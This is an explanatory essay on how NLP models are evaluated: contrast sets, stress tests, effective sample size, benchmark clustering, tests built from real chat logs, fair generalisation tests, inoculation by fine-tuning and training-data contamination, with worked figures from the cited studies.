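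Some edited items are also harder for people. The researchers tested themselves on four datasets. On Quoref, which asks whom or what a phrase refers to, their score fell from 95.2% on the original items to 88.4% on the edited ones. The model's score fell from 70.5% to 55.4%, so greater difficulty might explain nearly half of that drop. On the film reviews, the researchers scored almost the same on both versions.

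Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can show that a model puts the boundary between two answers in the wrong place, but not that the boundary is right everywhere, because nobody can write every possible edit. Similarly, passing HANS or the tests by Naik and colleagues shows only that a model can handle those items.

### The case for testing rare constructions

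One of the ten contrast sets concerns grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they describe the spaghetti. A parser scored 95.7% on a standard test, but it analysed both the original and the edited sentence correctly in only 17.3% of cases. It mostly relied on the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase itself. Gardner and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test would have revealed this, because any particular combination, such as "demanded talks with", is rare.

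Suppose a construction occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences. A natural test set of 10,000 sentences will contain about ten examples. If a model gets half of such sentences right in the long run, its score on ten of them has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so anything from two to eight correct answers would be unsurprising. Getting all ten right instead of all ten wrong would change the overall score by only 0.1 percentage points, less than that score's standard error of about 0.4. Collecting 1,000 natural examples would require searching about a million sentences. A template can produce 1,000 immediately, but they are so similar that they carry less information than 1,000 independent sentences.

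Rare constructions can also add up. If a language had 500 independent constructions, each appearing in 1 out of 1,000 sentences, 39% of sentences would contain at least one of them. A model that failed on all 500 would be unreliable, even though no single failure would noticeably change its score.

Even with enough natural examples, the cause of an error may remain unclear, because sentences with an unusual construction may also be longer than average or use rarer words. HANS avoids this by using words that are common in MNLI and, in the example of the actor and the judge, by keeping the words the same and changing only who did what. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that researchers were already making this case for controlled tests in the 1990s, while acknowledging that collections of real text reflect natural frequencies.

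### How current language models do

Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on the tests by Glockner, Naik, McCoy and their colleagues. Some evidence suggests that language models still struggle with the word relations that Glockner and colleagues tested. For example, "A dog jumping with a ball in its mouth" entails "An animal with a ball" but not "A cat with a ball". In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) gave language models information about such relations from a public database. Accuracy rose by more than 10% for some models, especially on pairs where the first sentence doesn't entail the second. But the method also combines several answers from the same model, which could account for part of the gain.

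Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models in a different way. They deleted all the nouns from each pair, which makes many items difficult or impossible for people to label. A model that still answers correctly must be using whatever is left. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model keeps:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

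They compared MNLI with ANLI, a successor whose annotators wrote hypotheses specifically to fool strong models. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 89.3% on MNLI. Without nouns, it kept 70% of its advantage over chance and was still right about 72% of the time. On ANLI, it scored 61.6% and kept only 19% of its advantage, so its accuracy without nouns was about 39%, close to chance. Seven of the eight models showed the same contrast. The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. It had the highest ANLI score, 77.9%, and kept 38% of its advantage there and 43% on MNLI. However, the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task. None of the eight models came from Anthropic or Google, and the only one from OpenAI was GPT-4o, from 2024.

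Deleting the nouns also made some models favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the damaged MNLI pairs. Its raw accuracy implies that it kept 22% of its advantage, but correcting for this preference raises the figure to 49%. A stress test that reported only accuracy would not have distinguished lost information from a preference for one label.

### Have the models seen the test?

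All three original tests are public, so their items and labels may be in the training data of any recent model. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes the usual check, which is to search for long word sequences that appear in both the test and the training data. This check requires access to the training data and can miss reworded items.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied this check to the open training data of OLMo 2, using 13-word sequences. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's, and hardly any long hypotheses from either. The ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, so the training data probably included the articles rather than the test. Having a premise in the training data also did not help the models handle damaged text. Of 80 comparisons between items whose premises were found and items whose premises were not, seven showed a statistically significant difference,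 some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

They also built 368 new items that none of the eight models could have seen. The premises were sentences published on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026, two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, and 14 volunteers checked the labels. Of these items, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known giveaways, such as negation in contradictions. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. This is good evidence that clues in the writing help models even when they can't have memorised the answers, though memorised answers may still raise scores on older tests.

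The 13-word check wouldn't work on much of HANS, because a sentence like "The doctors visited the lawyer" has only five words and could appear in unrelated text. Generating new sentences from the same templates wouldn't help either, since a model may have learned the templates themselves. If a current model scored 99% on HANS, it would be hard to tell whether it understood word order in general or had learned from the published examples. A low score would be easier to interpret, because having seen the answers is unlikely to make a model do worse.

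## What changes when the test inputs are real people's utterances?

Templates and added phrases let researchers control what a test contains, but hardly anyone would write the resulting sentences unprompted. Mussmann and colleagues recommend all-pairs tests because the examples are natural, unlike adversarial perturbations, and diverse, unlike stress tests. A test can have one of these properties without the other. A thousand questions from one user would all be real but might be very similar, while paid writers could produce very varied questions that no user would ask.

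### How a thousand examples can be worth twenty

Diversity matters because similar examples add little new information. Suppose a test has n examples in groups of m similar ones, such as sentences from the same template. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two examples from the same group. If ρ is 0, success on one example doesn't help predict success on the other, and if ρ is 1, the model gets either all of a group right or none.

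Each result is correlated with the m − 1 others in its group, which makes the average less certain. If a single result has variance σ², the average score has variance

σ² (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / n.

With independent examples it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give the same certainty, is therefore

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a within-template correlation of ρ = 0.5, 1,000 sentences from 10 templates are equivalent to 1,000 / 50.5, or about 20, independent examples. If the model's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, instead of 1.6 for 1,000 independent examples. More sentences from the same templates hardly help, since even 10,000 per template would be equivalent to only about 20 independent examples. With the same correlation, the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS, which come from 30 templates, would be equivalent to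 about 60.

This calculation treats the templates as a sample of a larger phenomenon, such as all the ways word order can change meaning. A researcher who cares only about those ten templates can measure accuracy on them precisely with 1,000 sentences.

All-pairs tests also contain related examples. The Quora test has 8.5 billion pairs but only about 130,000 questions, so one oddly worded question could cause thousands of errors. For N questions, 2(N − 2) replaces m − 1 in the formula, because each pair shares a question with that many others. With a correlation of 0.01, the 8.5 billion pairs would be equivalent to about 3.3 million independent ones. At ALBERT's rate of 28 errors per million, a sample of that size would contain about 90 errors, still enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

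The number of duplicate pairs overstates their variety, because a question asked many times produces many pairs. Ten questions with the same meaning form 45 duplicate pairs, as many as 90 questions that each have a single duplicate. Recall therefore depends heavily on the questions that many people asked. But 130,000 questions are far more diverse than 30 templates, so this part of the claim by Mussmann and colleagues is sound, at least for the kind of question that Quora released.

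### Hidden groups in ordinary benchmarks

Benchmarks without templates can also contain groups of similar items. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) give the example of a benchmark with twelve prompts, seven of them about mathematics. The model that is best at mathematics may rank first, even if another model would suit most users better.

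The Microsoft researchers looked for such groups in four benchmarks, each with results from 8 to 14 language models. For every prompt, they listed which models got it right, then compared the lists. As a control, they shuffled each model's results among the prompts, which leaves its accuracy unchanged. On three of the benchmarks, the real lists formed much clearer clusters than the shuffled ones. On the inference benchmark ANLI, the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are and can't exceed 1, was 0.52 for the real lists and 0.21 for the shuffled ones. The difference was much smaller on a benchmark of news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the real lists scored 0.25 and the shuffled ones 0.21.

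Prompts in clusters like these may still test different skills. If every model fails the same hundred prompts, the lists for those prompts will match even if the reason for failure differs from prompt to prompt.

Ailem and colleagues then changed the weight of each prompt. In one version, they counted only the most typical prompt in each cluster. In others, they counted all the prompts but gave more weight to either the typical or the unusual ones. Some models moved as many as five places in the ranking.

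Across 100,000 sets of random weights, scores varied by up to 10% on three benchmarks, and the two best models on ANLI swapped ranks in about half of the trials. On the news summaries, the ranking almost never changed.

However, random weights would have much the same effect even if the prompts were completely independent. For a model that gets 70% of 1,200 prompts right, weights drawn this way produce scores with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The highest and lowest of 100,000 such scores would typically be more than ten points apart. The swaps on ANLI therefore mainly show that the two best models were almost tied. The changes under the cluster-based weights are more relevant to diversity, though a test with only one prompt per cluster is much smaller and noisier.

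The researchers' most useful result may be their attempt to explain the clusters. On ANLI, similarity between the reasons annotators gave for a model's mistakes on two prompts predicted whether the same models would get them right, but similarity between the prompts' texts did not. One annotator, for example, wrote that the system "did not add up the losses from both sets". A test can therefore cover many topics and still probe the same few weaknesses.

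Choosing prompts for variety can also make a test harder. When Ailem and colleagues rebuilt ANLI by repeatedly adding the prompt that differed most from those already chosen, every model scored about 50% on the first 400 prompts. When they added prompts at random, the scores stayed close to those on the full benchmark.

### Questions from people who don't know the answer

The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD's questions had the paragraph in front of them, so they could borrow its words. Shared wording seems to help models. Jia added a misleading sentence to each paragraph and examined the questions that the reading model BiDAF had originally answered correctly. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

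Jia describes two datasets whose questions come from people who hadn't seen the text. In QuAC, crowdworkers ask for information about a passage hidden from them. Natural Questions uses questions that people typed into Google. A search engine finds a Wikipedia article for each question, and annotators decide whether the article answers it. QuAC's crowdworkers are paid to write questions, but like the Google users, they can't know whether the text contains an answer.

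The text often doesn't contain the answer to a real user's question. In WikiQA, whose questions come from Bing users, 59% of the questions have no correct sentence among the candidates. A model that has learned from SQuAD to pick the most promising phrase would answer these questions incorrectly.

Paid writers may also leave clues to the correct label in what they write. Jia cites research in which models labelled SNLI's sentence pairs surprisingly well from the hypothesis alone, and other research in which the style of a short story's ending often showed that it was the false one. Real utterances don't contain these clues, but selecting them can introduce others, such as how often a question appears, which helps to predict Quora's labels.

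### What SQuAD 2.0 gained and lost

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tried to fix SQuAD by adding over 50,000 unanswerable questions. They asked crowdworkers to write questions about the paragraph's topic that resembled the answerable ones. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer, so that a model couldn't reject a question about a date just because the text had no dates.

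In 2020, Jia criticised this approach. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been too influenced by his earlier work on misleading sentences and had sought the most challenging questions "at the cost of both diversity and naturalness". Real users might not ask such questions. The questions also stopped being very difficult once models could train on them, and by 2020 the best models did very well on SQuAD 2.0.

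Later research found that training on SQuAD 2.0 had side effects. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) compares two versions of RoBERTa on a question whose answer is "Nevada", after an attack that introduced "DartFord" as a false answer. The version trained on the original SQuAD answered "DartFord". The version trained on SQuAD 2.0 classified the question as unanswerable, although the right answer was still in the text.

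SQuAD 2.0 did not use natural questions because the paper argued that pairing existing questions with other texts produced unanswerable questions that were too easy. Jia later pointed out that this argument was based on datasets with similar numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The all-pairs results show that easy examples can make a test hard if there are enough of them.

### Real typos and artificial ones

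Tests can also use natural text instead of artificial spelling errors. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, presents MTNT, a test of how well models translate noisy text from social media. Translation models at the time were usually trained on news and parliamentary proceedings, which have more regular spelling and a more formal tone.

Belinkov and Bisk (2018), cited by Michel, found that synthetic and natural noise both break translation models. But the two kinds of noise can differ in their effects. People make some errors far more often than others, and training text from the internet probably contains "definately" many times. A program that swaps letters at random mostly produces strings that are rare in that text, so it may exaggerate the harm from ordinary misspellings. But it also leaves out slang, abbreviations and sudden changes of language,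 so it may underestimate how hard social media posts are.

Natural text makes it harder to tell what caused a model's error. A model may translate a post badly because of its spelling, its slang or its unfamiliar topic. Researchers could separate the effect of spelling from the others by correcting only the spelling in a copy of each post and comparing the two translations. This would keep the spelling errors people really make while changing one thing at a time, as a stress test does.

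### Rewording the questions in a benchmark

People also ask the same question in different words, whereas a benchmark usually has one wording for each. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They gave all the versions to 34 language models without changing the answer options. On average, a model's answer differed between wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

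The researchers repeatedly built tests by choosing one of the six wordings of each question at random, and measured accuracy on each test. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, 28 models scored higher on the original wording than on these mixed tests, five scored about the same and one scored lower.

These counts show the direction of the change but not its size. An average over thousands of questions barely depends on which wordings are chosen. For instance, if the wording matters for 15% of 14,000 questions, the standard deviation between mixtures is less than 0.2 points, so a model can be among the 28 after losing only a few tenths of a point. Average accuracy on the paraphrases was about 54%. On the originals it was 59% with benchmarks weighted equally and 55% with questions weighted equally, so the typical loss could be about five points or under one point.

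Rewording the questions hardly changed the models' ranking. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Rewording doesn't change a benchmark's mix of topics and skills, whereas the new weights that Ailem and colleagues tried could. A ranking may therefore stay the same when the questions are reworded but still depend on which questions are chosen.

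Scores may have fallen because the models are sensitive to wording or because they memorised the original questions. Lunardi and colleagues suspect memorisation because more models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks this trend was not statistically significant. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, a common problem with automatically altered texts. The researchers judged the paraphrases mainly by how the 34 models responded to them and plan to add manual checks.

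GPT-4o mini also doesn't reword questions the way a typical user would. The researchers told it to preserve the meaning and turn fragments into complete sentences, whereas a person in a hurry might leave out half of the question. The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to tidy rewordings, and messy ones could hurt performance more.

### Tests made from chat logs

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes two very large collections of real requests that researchers can now use. WildChat has a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who agreed to share them on Hugging Face between April 2023 and May 2024. Its users often make ambiguous requests or switch between languages. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models, collected through a public demo and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models.

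A benchmark built from a log of user requests usually includes only selected requests. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that scientists made to AI agents, reviews several such benchmarks. WildBench takes 1,024 challenging tasks from more than a million conversations. Arena-Hard selects difficult prompts automatically, and its developers measured how well the resulting set separates models.

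A benchmark made up only of hard prompts from real users doesn't measure how well a model handles ordinary use. Suppose that 5% of requests are hard, and that a model handles 60% of those and 95% of the others. It would handle about 93% of all requests but score 60% on the benchmark. Selecting prompts that separate models well also makes the models look more different than most users would find them.

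Some benchmarks select real requests for other reasons. RealClawBench rebuilds 281 tasks from real sessions between software developers and AI agents, and the best of 14 models solved 65.8% of them. It includes only tasks whose results a program can check, so this score is weak evidence of how well models handle requests whose success is a matter of judgement. RAVine (2025), a benchmark for AI search, uses 84 real Bing queries, but annotators had already picked them by hand, often favouring questions that require several sources.

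*K-Bench* leaves its requests unedited and uses judges to grade the answers. This keeps the inputs realistic but can make the scores less reliable. If a judge misgrades 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, models that are right 90% and 80% of the time will score 82% and 74%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. *Prosa* (2026), a test built from real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, has the judge answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each response and filters that list automatically.

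Other developers generate new conversations that resemble real ones, partly to protect users' privacy. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) started from real logs and had a language model play the user. The dialogue was too well organised, so human experts rewrote the user's side. A model that works well with the simulated user might still fail when a real user leaves out a detail or refers to something much earlier in the conversation.

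*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that a test made entirely of polished expert questions will miss important failures. Its test sets therefore include lightly edited real prompts. They also include prompts written by experts, because users rarely ask about some of the most dangerous situations. About 65% of the prompts should stay the same from one round to the next so that scores remain comparable. The developers keep the test sets secret to stop companies from tuning their models to them.

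These are good reasons to expect different results from real prompts, but they don't show how large the difference is. Researchers could measure it by giving the same models real and expert-written prompts on the same topics and grading all the answers the same way.

### Random pairs are realistic for few tasks

An all-pairs test uses real utterances, but the test-maker creates the pairs. Random pairs are realistic for finding duplicates in an archive or for the first stage of a search, but few other systems receive them. A program that marks exams, for example, compares a student's answer with the model answer to the same question, so its inputs are normally closely related pairs. Success on random pairs would be a poor guide to how well it marks exams.

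Even for deduplication, the positive rate in the Quora test depends on how the questions were chosen. They are in the dataset because the company had already paired them with others, often similar ones, so a random sample from the site would probably contain fewer duplicates per question.

### Who and what a log leaves out

A log contains only what one platform's users chose to ask. People who seek out Chatbot Arena probably know more about AI than most, and people who agree to publish their conversations may avoid asking about medical or legal problems. WildChat ends in May 2024, so it doesn't include what people ask of newer systems that can work on a task for hours.

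The formula for effective sample size also applies here, with users as the groups. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* puts the number of internet addresses in LMSYS-Chat-1M at up to 210,000, or about five conversations per address. If each address contributed equally and the correlation within an address were 0.1, the million conversations would be equivalent to about 730,000 independent ones. But a few people may account for much of the traffic. If 1% of the addresses produced half of the conversations, the effective sample size would fall to about 77,000, and the average would largely reflect those users' habits.

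Like any overall score, an average over a log can hide a serious failure that affects few people, such as those who write in a language the model handles badly. Rare harms are even harder to see. If a dangerous request occurs once in 10,000 conversations, somebody would have to find about 100 of them in a log of a million.

Developers can avoid this problem by testing each group separately and using the log only to estimate each group's share of requests. The overall score is then the average of the model's accuracy on each group, weighted by those shares. A thousand prompts in the neglected language would measure accuracy there with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Where real prompts are scarce, developers could add expert-written ones, provided these resemble what people in that group would write.

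## Does a failed test reveal a weak model or missing training data?

The inference model ESIM failed on almost every sentence pair that named two different planets. Its design may make it hard to learn that different planets are mutually exclusive, or its training data may have contained too few such pairs. Developers need to know which, because they would fix the first problem by changing the model and the second by adding examples.

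### When is a test fair?

Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test of generalisation is fair only if the training data contain enough information to determine the right answers. Otherwise, a low score may reflect a gap in the data that no model could have overcome.

Their simplest example uses sentences of the form "if A, then B", where A and B are each "true" or "false" and B may have "not" in front of it. Such a sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. There are eight of these sentences, and four are enough for training:

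- if true, then false
- if true, then not false
- if false, then true
- if false, then not true

Together, the training sentences show what "not" does to both truth values and what "if" does to all four combinations. A learner that remembers the result of each step can then work out that "if true, then not true" is false, even though it has never seen that sentence, because "not true" is false and "if true, then false" is false. Without the fourth training sentence, the training data would not show what "not" does to "true", and the test would be unfair.

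Geiger and colleagues call a training set fair if a simple baseline learner can get the whole task right by memorising the result of every step. By this standard, they judge two earlier logic tests unfair because the training data left out whole patterns of inference.

Geiger and colleagues built a fair but difficult inference task from artificial sentences with words like "every", "some" and "no". Translated into English, one example is that if every tall kid happily kicks every rock, then no tall kid fails to kick some large rock. Each model trained on 500,000 pairs and also learned the correct relation between the smaller phrases. Four standard neural networks scored between 47% and 54% on new pairs, where guessing would score 33%. One had reached 98% on its training pairs. Two networks that combined both sentences step by step along the correct tree of phrases scored 80% and 90%. Doubling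 the size of the word representations barely changed the results, so the researchers blame the architecture of the standard models.

However, the two successful networks and the baseline learner that defines fairness all had the correct tree built in. No finite set of examples determines the right answer without some assumption of this kind. For example, the rule "call every unfamiliar sentence false" also fits the four training sentences above. A model that fails a fair test therefore lacks either the baseline's assumption about how meanings combine or the ability to apply it.

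For ordinary text, nobody can list all the steps needed to reach the right answer, so it's hard to prove that a test such as HANS is fair. The 100 BERT models shared the same training data, but their HANS scores varied widely, which suggests that the data didn't determine how to answer HANS examples.

### Is the all-pairs test fair?

Mussmann and colleagues cite this work when they claim that their test is fair. They split the Quora questions at random, and a developer may request the label of any of the 38 billion training pairs. Every kind of pair in the test should therefore also be available for training, including pairs of unrelated questions. A model moved to an unseen domain may not have access to the training examples it needs. It can't learn from film reviews, for example, what "discharge" means in a hospital record.

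This guarantee is weaker than the one in the logic example because it doesn't specify how many labels a developer would need. The experiments had a budget of 232,100 labels, about one for every 164,000 training pairs. Models can also pass some out-of-domain tests. ESIM did as well on MNLI genres it had never seen as on those it had.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the four models that performed so badly on all pairs. The all-pairs test is fair when the developer can choose the training data, but these models were trained only on Quora's original pairs, so the test was a shift to a new distribution. Their failure is at least as much evidence about the dataset as about the models.

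### Collecting the pairs a model is unsure about

Labelling random pairs would waste nearly the whole budget on obvious negatives. Mussmann and colleagues instead used active learning. Their procedure for Quora was as follows:

1. Turn each training question into an embedding using BERT, before any training on the task. Label the 2,048 pairs with the most similar embeddings.
2. Train CosineBERT on all the labelled pairs. It estimates the probability that two questions are duplicates as p = σ( w · cos(e₁, e₂) + b ). Here e₁ and e₂ are the separate embeddings of the two questions, cos measures how closely they point in the same direction, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability.
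3. Embed every question again with the trained model, and find the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each one.
4. From these candidates, select the pairs with p closest to 1/2 and label them.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat with batches that are each 1.5 times as large as the last, until there are ten batches in all.

The search is practical because the model embeds each question separately. It processes each of about 276,000 questions once, and the nearest-neighbour search leaves less than 1% of the 38 billion pairs to consider. Because the weight w is positive, the closest pairs always have the highest probabilities of being duplicates. Duplicates are so rare that even pairs with a probability of only 1/2 are among the closest.

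This method is called uncertainty sampling. Adaptive retrieval follows the same steps but selects the pairs most likely to be duplicates. Static retrieval uses the whole budget at once on the pairs that the untrained BERT scores as most similar. The table shows how well CosineBERT did on the all-pairs tests after training on the pairs each method selected.

| Training pairs | AP, Quora | AP, WikiQA | Positives in Quora training data |
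|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1 |
| Original dataset | 15.4% | 2.2% | 124,625 |
| Static retrieval | 25.1% | 8.2% | 16,422 |
| Adaptive retrieval | 32.4% | 15.1% | 103,181 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 32.5% | 20.1% | 87,594 |

Random selection found a single duplicate among 232,100 pairs. Static retrieval found about an eighth as many duplicates as the original dataset contains, yet it led to a much higher AP, so a lack of positives can't explain the original dataset's lower AP. On the development data, uncertainty sampling, which chooses pairs in rounds, reached an AP of 22.6% with 16,640 labels, while static retrieval reached 21.9% with all 232,100.

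### The choice of negatives and the choice of model

To test how much the negatives matter, Mussmann and colleagues used stratified sampling, which draws positives and negatives separately at random, to collect as many of each as uncertainty sampling had. CosineBERT's AP on Quora was 19.0% with stratified sampling and 32.5% with uncertainty sampling. On WikiQA, it was 8.5% and 20.1%. Including every known positive raised the stratified sampling results only to 22.2% on Quora and 9.1% on WikiQA. Stratified sampling did worse despite the unrealistic advantage of knowing the positives in advance, so uncertainty sampling probably selected more useful negatives.

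But the same data can be adequate for one model and inadequate for another. These are the APs on Quora for CosineBERT and for the ordinary BERT detector:

| Training pairs | CosineBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 15.4% | 2.4% |
| Static retrieval | 25.1% | 1.9% |
| Stratified sampling | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 32.5% | 8.9% |

Stratified sampling, which supplies plenty of unrelated pairs, nearly closed the gap between the two models. This supports the idea that CosineBERT's design had partly made up for the lack of such pairs on Quora, though it did not on WikiQA.

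The gains from active learning transferred only partly to BERT. Its AP rose from 2.4% to 8.9% with the pairs that CosineBERT had selected, but BERT did much better with random negatives. This is probably because CosineBERT could already reject unrelated pairs and so rarely selected them, while BERT still needed to train on them. Which data is missing therefore depends on the model.

The labelling was simulated. When the method selected a pair, it received the imputed label, which was "no" for any duplicate that Quora had missed. Since uncertainty sampling selects similar questions, it probably picked many of these missed duplicates and trained the model to reject them. Human annotators would correct some of those errors, but they would also disagree about close cases, which are the ones the method selects, so real labelling could give better or worse results.

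### Retraining on an attack

Even if training on new examples fixes a failure, the model may have lacked more than data. An experiment with AddSent, the attack that adds a misleading sentence to a paragraph, shows why. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) generated a misleading sentence for each SQuAD training example, without the crowdworkers' corrections, and trained the reading model BiDAF on these examples together with the originals.

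They also built a variant of the attack, AddSentMod, which puts the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The table shows F1 scores.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| AddSent | 34.8% | 70.4% |
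| AddSentMod | 34.3% | 39.2% |

Retraining BiDAF almost eliminated the problem on AddSent but raised its score by only five points on the variant. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers, which it could do without checking whether a sentence was about the right person. Anyone who tested the retrained model only on AddSent would have concluded that BiDAF just needed to see misleading sentences in training to learn to resist them.

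*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports the same weakness on AddSentMod and finds that training on highly varied misleading sentences makes models more robust. The poor result on AddSentMod therefore shows that AddSent's examples were too uniform, but BiDAF might still have learned the intended skill from more varied ones.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned retraining into a method of diagnosis. They take a model that has finished training on an original dataset, train it a little more on a few examples from a challenge test, and measure it again on both tests. They distinguish three outcomes:

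- **The model now does well on both tests.** The original training data probably lacked examples like those in the challenge.
- **Neither score changes much.** The model probably has a weakness that a few examples can't fix.
- **The score on the original test falls.** The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because their labels have different frequencies or because one of them contains giveaways.

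Liu and colleagues applied this method to ESIM and Decomposable Attention on five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests, and to two reading comprehension models on SQuAD with misleading sentences added. They used up to 1,000 challenge examples.

| Challenge | Score on the challenge | Score on the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | Almost recovers | Stays high |
| Spelling, length | Hardly improves | Stays the same |
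| Numbers | Fully recovers | Falls |
| Misleading sentences | Partly recovers | Falls |

For word overlap and negation, 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's performance gap. MNLI's training data has so many pairs that 100 is less than 0.03% of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the failures on these tests came from gaps in the training data that were easy to fill. But every negation example contains the phrase "and false is not true", so ESIM may have learned only to ignore that phrase. A version of the test with a different irrelevant phrase, comparable to AddSentMod, would help show whether it did.

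The numbers test looked like an even easier success, since ESIM recovered fully after 100 examples. It is hard to believe that 100 examples taught it arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, none of which involves calculation, label 82% of the dataset correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
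2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

These rules would be useless on MNLI, which may explain why the models' scores there fell. Similarly, training BiDAF on 400 misleading sentences closed about 60% of its gap but lowered its score on the original SQuAD by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to exploit the fixed position of the added sentence. They left out the antonym test because all its answers are "contradiction", so a model could succeed by learning to always give that answer.

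A lack of improvement also doesn't prove that the model is weak. With a large vocabulary, 1,000 spelling errors cover only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a model might need many more examples. ESIM's initial gap on the length test was only 2.5 points, which left little to recover. Still, a version of ESIM that also read the letters of each word adapted no better to misspellings, so the problem seems to go beyond how ESIM represents words. Separate evidence suggests that changing the model can help with typos. Jia reports that an encoding layer designed to keep typos from affecting the rest of the model raised average accuracy under adversarial typos from 7% to 71% across six GLUE datasets.

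The method has given mixed results for later models too. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples from a table-reasoning task. The model improved on the altered examples but got worse on the original tests, although the researchers had expected a good model to handle both. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses challenge examples to improve models rather than to diagnose their weaknesses, and considers the concern that a model may overfit to quirks of the challenge set.

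### Models trained on undisclosed data

All these diagnoses require knowing what a model had seen before the test, which outsiders can't know for most current language models. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that only nine of 30 models had public training data or published statistics on how much of it overlapped with the test sets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed this overlap.

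When a model's training data is undisclosed, outsiders cannot verify whether test data is "in-distribution" or "unseen". *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, tries to get around this problem. It measures how the performance of open models changes on data known to differ from their training data, then checks whether closed models show the same pattern. A matching drop is only indirect evidence that the data also differs from the closed models' training data, because it could simply be harder for every model.

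Even open training data can be hard to check. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which pose or solve the same problem as a test item in different words or code. For example, one test item asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does this. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming benchmark. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

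They then split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the unseen one. It didn't rise on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there throughout. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed 500 rewritten items into a training set of 10,000 examples. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the version trained on clean data got worse during training.

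These results resemble inoculation, except that with web data nobody plans the exposure or records how much there was. A current model might pass a stress test because its training data contained hundreds of similar items, even if none matches a test item word for word. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance, to see whether an improvement carries over. AddSentMod served this purpose in the BiDAF experiment. Some improvements do carry over, as when training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

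A failure on a common phenomenon like negation suggests a weakness in the model or in how it was trained, because large training sets probably include many examples of it. Missing data are a more plausible explanation for a failure on a rare dialect. A search of the training data can confirm that relevant examples exist but can rarely rule them out. Spiesberger and colleagues searched only a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If the full data contained 100 relevant documents, a random sample of that size would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing all of them.

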